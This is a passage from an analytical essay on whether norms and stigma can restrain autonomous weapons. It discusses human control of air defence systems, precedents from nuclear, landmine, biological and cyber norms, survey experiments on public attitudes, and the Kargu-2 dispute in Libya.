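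Both governments and campaigners have endorsed some existing defensive systems. In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that a human assessed every target in UK operations. He said that humans also acquired the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, a close-in gun, which still needed a person's authorisation to fire. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate "within the bounds of meaningful human control", noting that they target munitions in fairly controlled settings and that a human can override them.

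The campaign's position is some of the best evidence for Bode and Huelss's argument, because the campaign had no military interest in these weapons. Its position may have been a tactical concession, since 89 states operate air defence systems and few would sign a treaty that outlawed them. But even if it was, existing practice had limited what the strongest advocates of human control were prepared to ask for.

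### A norm, or shared incentives?

A realist could explain the catalogue of air defence systems without referring to norms. Navies face the same fast anti-ship missiles, so those that want their ships to survive will automate, whatever they believe about appropriate conduct. On this view, sixty countries behave similarly because they face the same threat. Bode and Huelss can answer that a practice that begins with incentives may still become a norm later. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the practice alone whether it has happened.

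Weapons that put less time pressure on their operators offer a useful comparison. The operator of a munition that can circle for hours usually has longer to think than the crew of a close-in gun. If militaries had come to see reduced control as proper in itself, we might expect them to drop human approval here too, but most manufacturers still describe a person as being in or on the loop. Bode and Watts even urge states to "affirm, retain, and strengthen" the current standard of direct human assessment of targets. If that is the current standard, it is more demanding than the one Bode describes. Jamming complicates the comparison because it can cut the operator's link, which gives militaries a different reason to let the munition act alone.

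Bode and Huelss's account also risks circular reasoning because they reject the idea that a norm exists independently of the behaviour it guides. If a practice both creates a norm and is the only proof of it, every widespread habit becomes a norm by definition. Finnemore and Sikkink avoid this problem by keeping evidence of a norm separate from behaviour. In their 2024 essay, Huelss and Bode make the problem plainer by acknowledging that normality and normativity usually can't be separated in empirical work. The essay went through open peer review and received two approvals and one approval with reservations.

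The argument is easier to defend if it claims that practice changes the meaning of "human control". Researchers could then compare what officials accepted as adequate control before and after a weapon became common. The minister's answer and the campaign's statement are the right kind of evidence for this, but they are only two statements.

Lesch, who compares several practice theories, recommends starting from controversies, when people have to defend or criticise what they usually do. The Patriot incidents were such a controversy, and they count partly against Bode and Watts's argument. The two aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of the system's eleven engagements in the invasion of Iraq, a rate that the US Army called "unacceptable". New rules then required crews to get specific permission from air force controllers before firing. According to John Hawley, an expert on the Patriot, this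 "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. The US military gave up effectiveness to regain control, at least for a time. After the Vincennes disaster, the navy likewise spent seven years on research that led to changes in the Aegis displays. Bode and Watts reply that neither episode led to a deeper review of whether air defence should go on becoming more automated.

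### Secrecy and military resistance

Much of the evidence that would settle these questions is secret. Bode and Watts relied on manufacturers' marketing, government factsheets, think-tank reports, news coverage and existing databases. They warn that their entries are indicative and that a system with an automatic mode may not be used in that mode. Rules of engagement, which set out when a crew may fire, are seldom public and change with the conflict. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to diplomats. Open sources therefore provide fairly good evidence of what weapons can do, but much poorer evidence of what soldiers think they should do with them.

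Bode and Huelss recommend interviews and direct observation, which would help but depend on militaries granting access. The problem is greatest for decision-support systems. Bode says most open reporting covers only a few cases, yet she treats these as representative. The militaries that journalists write about most are fighting major wars, so they may well take more risks with new software than other militaries do.

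Some procedural norms discourage autonomy. Bode and Huelss say officers might want autonomy because software can handle more information than people can, a weapon that needs no radio link is harder to jam, and machines may prove cheaper than soldiers. But they concede that armed forces are organised around control and dislike giving it up. The US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them, and one explanation they cite is "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". They expect the pressures towards autonomy to outweigh this resistance, especially once one state has gained an advantage, but offer no method for weighing the two. We therefore can't predict from the idea of a procedural norm alone whether a military will loosen human control or tighten it.

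## Evidence from past weapons and surveys: can stigma work without verification?

Stigma is a mark of disgrace attached to a weapon or act, which damages the standing of any state that uses the weapon or commits the act. Campaigners for rules on autonomous weapons hope to rely heavily on stigma because compliance would be so hard to verify. They claim that fear of disgrace can restrain states even where inspectors cannot. This claim has four steps, and each requires someone to know something about what militaries do.

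| Step | What others need to know |
|---|---|
| States come to expect one another not to use the weapon | What counts as using it, and that most others are refraining |
| A breach becomes visible | What happened |
| The violator loses standing or has to justify itself | Who did it, with enough confidence to accuse them |
| Other states hold back in anticipation | That a breach of their own would probably come out |

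Doing without inspectors removes none of these requirements. It means that victims, journalists, defectors and intelligence agencies have to supply the information instead.

A government that had fully internalised a norm would comply without verification, but governments worry most about rivals that may not have internalised it.

### Nuclear weapons and landmines

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation can explain why nuclear powers have not used these weapons on one another, but it less readily explains why they have spared enemies that could not strike back. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Nina Tannenwald compared the bombing of Japan with later American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She argued that American leaders had come to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate, or feared that others would condemn them for using one.

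In her account of Korea, as summarised in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025), many in Eisenhower's administration believed that atomic weapons could halt China's counteroffensive, but concern about public reaction at home and abroad held Eisenhower back. Goddard and Larkin also set out the rationalist alternative, in which leaders refrain because a non-nuclear enemy's patron might retaliate or because using the weapons would set a precedent for others. Both explanations fit much of the same record.

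On either account, nobody needed an inspector to detect a breach, because a nuclear explosion is impossible to hide or to mistake for anything else. The nuclear taboo is therefore evidence that stigma can be powerful when everyone would know about a breach, but it provides little evidence about conduct that a state can conceal.

Goddard and Larkin also warn that the meaning of even a strong norm can change. Governments might defend low-yield, precisely guided nuclear weapons as sparing civilians, which would use one humanitarian norm to weaken another. Some supporters of autonomous weapons already argue similarly that software will one day tell civilians from fighters better than soldiers can.

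Anti-personnel landmines are a closer parallel in one respect, because armies used them routinely and thought them useful. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price argued that campaigners changed this by publicising what mines do to civilians, linking them to already stigmatised weapons such as poison gas, and making governments justify keeping mines. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, adds that it helped that civil society groups led the campaign and Canada coordinated it, because nobody suspected them of a geopolitical agenda. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa.

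Constructivists emphasize states that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States is one of them, yet it has not laid anti-personnel mines on any scale since the 1991 Gulf War. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, records one later use, of a single device in Afghanistan in 2002. More than fifty countries once made these mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Price took restraint by non-members as a sign that the norm influenced them too. But the United States had little need for mines in most of its later wars, when it controlled the air. In November 2024, it also agreed to supply them to Ukraine.

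The Mine Ban Treaty has only weak formal checks. Its members report every year on their stockpiles and can request a fact-finding mission, but no agency carries out routine inspections. Mine use can still be detected in other ways, because mines stay in the ground and injure people, and deminers can identify the type and often work out who laid them.

### The Soviet programme and the 2025 withdrawals

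The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak, but scientists outside the Soviet Union disagreed about it for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. President Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a study in *Science* showing that most victims had lived or worked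 in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The cause took fifteen years to settle because the Soviet cover story was plausible enough to keep the accusation in dispute.

Constructivists can reply that the secrecy is evidence of a norm. Soviet leaders lied because they knew an open programme would harm them, and there is no confirmed case of their using these weapons in war after signing. That is a fair point, but the treaty was supposed to stop states from having such weapons at all. The comparison is also discouraging for efforts to restrain autonomous weapons. A state that uses a secret germ arsenal risks exposure because an unusual outbreak invites investigation, but it could use a secret autonomous mode every day because the strikes would look like any others.

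The norm against anti-personnel mines failed in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave formal notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Ukraine, whose withdrawal could not have taken effect while it was at war, said it was suspending the treaty instead. The five countries that left were democracies with a free press and close ties to the countries that had promoted the ban, so they should have been unusually sensitive to stigma, but they judged the Russian army to be the greater danger.

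Defenders of the norm can point out that the five states withdrew legally, gave their reasons and promised to keep protecting civilians. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as a sign that governments still recognise an obligation. About 160 states remain in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March, and Finland announced its plans two weeks later. Leaving together probably made withdrawal less embarrassing for each of them, much as states joining together in a cascade make a norm harder to resist.

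Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they would not have kept Finland in the mine treaty. A campaign against autonomous weapons could face both secret violations and withdrawals, because the states that feel most threatened have the strongest reasons to want such weapons and could also hide how they use them.

### Cyber norms, the nearest precedent

In cyber operations, as in military AI, outsiders struggle to see who did what. In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), Finnemore and the legal scholar Duncan Hollis treat norm-building as a continuing social process that cannot end with announcing a well-drafted rule.

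Finnemore's main example is the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The United States condemned this for years without creating a norm. In May 2014, the US government indicted five Chinese hackers, partly to counter the expectation that states could acceptably spy for commercial advantage. China and the United States reached an agreement on such theft in 2015, and other G20 countries followed. She argues that a norm started to take shape only after that.

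The agreement's effect on China's behaviour is harder to judge. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Fear of sanctions and a reorganisation of the Chinese military could explain the decline just as well as a norm could.

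Still, the United States could at least make an accusation. Hackers leave traces on their victims' networks that private companies and intelligence agencies can analyse. Finnemore and Hollis's *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) divides an accusation into attributing the act, exposing it and condemning it, and argues that accusations can help to build norms as well as enforce them. With autonomous weapons, attribution is harder in one way, because a hacked company holds part of the evidence itself, whereas the record of whether an operator approved a drone strike normally stays with the military that carried it out.

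Finnemore also distinguishes norms, which identify who should do what, from principles, which can leave this vague and are often easier for governments to accept as a result. By this definition, the understanding between the United States and China on military AI is closer to a principle, so even a well-informed accuser would have trouble saying what counted as a breach.

### What experiments find about public attitudes

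If stigma restrains governments, some of that stigma should come from their own citizens. Researchers study this with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different versions of a scenario and compare their answers.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested whether Americans hold a nuclear taboo. Participants chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda target, and the conventional strike's chance of success varied. When the two strikes were equally effective, about a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to work, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, with little resemblance to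 a taboo.

Later experiments have complicated this conclusion. According to Goddard and Larkin, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the study with added questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against targeting civilians did significantly constrain opinion. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on online experiments begun in 2019 about an imagined war with Iran, finds that people share no general approach to nuclear use, because much depends on the context and the individual.

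*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026) provides the best recent evidence that weapons themselves carry a stigma. In its January 2023 experiment, 1,046 American adults judged military strikes that varied at random in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and effectiveness. Expected deaths mattered most. With deaths and effectiveness held constant, people most preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often chose an operation with a favoured weapon over one that was more effective or killed fewer people. This suggests that stigma can attach to a category of weapon, but the experiment did not include autonomous weapons, which are also much harder to recognise as a category.

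Early experiments found that attitudes towards autonomous weapons shifted easily. In Michael Horowitz's 2015 study of Americans, support was 61 per cent when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they were offensive and no more effective, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only conditions that favoured the weapons, leaving out civilian deaths and malfunctions. Horowitz denied the bias in a reply on the same blog, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He pointed to a weakness of ordinary polls, in which people who dislike all weapons will say they oppose autonomous ones.

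*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, added civilian deaths to the scenario. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria and chose between a drone flown remotely by a pilot and one that selects its own targets. Only 7 per cent of those told nothing about errors chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled, implying support of roughly 13 per cent, when participants learned that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. The odds rose another tenfold, implying roughly 60 per cent, when the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake.

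Much of the initial aversion may therefore come from a belief that autonomous drones are less accurate. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable made no significant difference, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. Carpenter's objection to Horowitz still partly applies, though, because no version described the autonomous drone as less accurate than the piloted one.

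A newer experiment suggests that this is not limited to Americans. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting errors, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Respondents in China were more supportive overall.

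Ordinary polls find more opposition, though not always a majority. Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) reported that 61 per cent of respondents opposed killer robots in a December 2018 poll that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned in 26 countries. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed when people imagined another country building them first. This seriously weakens a stigma, since governments usually justify new weapons by pointing to a rival.

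*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the largest recent survey, covered 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Of six military uses of AI, a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom. People who objected to machine killing on principle were less supportive of this system, but their objection did not extend to military AI in general. Because the survey did not randomise what people read, it can't show what caused these attitudes.

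### From the public to the government

These surveys don't measure how governments behave. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that because public support for nuclear use is so high and so easily moved, restraint may depend on elites. The taboo could therefore be weak among the public but strong among the few people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Public opinion seems to influence officials, though it can push them toward using a weapon as well as away from it. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Evidence that the public supported nuclear use made them more willing to endorse it against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons. The effect was weaker for retaliation after a nuclear attack. If the same holds for autonomous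 weapons, and a government convinces voters that its drones are accurate, public opinion might encourage officials to use them.

Participants in experiments also know whether a weapon is autonomous, which citizens rarely do. Everyone in the Nigerian scenario knew which drone would choose its own targets. After a real strike, the public would usually have to rely on the military to say whether the drone had chosen its target.

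### The Kargu-2 dispute

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used such weapons against retreating fighters in March 2020. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Bode reads this as an allegation that the drones attacked without human supervision. But the panel published no evidence showing which mode any drone was in, and did not say that any had killed anyone.

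STM answered that its drones' missions are "fully performed by the operator". Bode records that before the report came out, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and image processing based on deep learning. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a drone may have an autonomous mode that its operators never switched on in Libya.

The UN panel could establish that the drones had reached Libya in breach of the embargo, because hardware can be photographed and traced. But wreckage doesn't normally reveal whether a person approved the attack. The accusation therefore stopped between the second step and the third, because outsiders knew about the strike but not whether the drones had attacked without human approval, which was the act that was supposed to be disgraceful. STM did feel a need to explain itself, which suggests that it expected autonomous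 killing to look bad. But its denial did it little harm, and other manufacturers could reasonably conclude that they can advertise autonomy to buyers and deny it when critics ask.

Campaigners could try to attach the stigma to something easier to see. They could condemn any weapon that has an autonomous attack mode, whether or not anyone uses it, since brochures and sales demonstrations often disclose the mode. But this would also condemn many air defence systems that governments, and even the campaign, have accepted. Or they could condemn the civilian deaths that autonomous weapons cause. Deaths are easier to document, but an army could respond by showing that its software makes fewer mistakes than its pilots, and the experiments suggest that this would satisfy much of the public.

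A third possibility is to put the burden of proof on the accused, as campaigners did when they made governments justify keeping landmines. A military that said a person had approved a strike would have to release the drone's records, and others would treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion. This would bring back a form of verification, and outsiders would still need a way to tell whether the military had altered the records.
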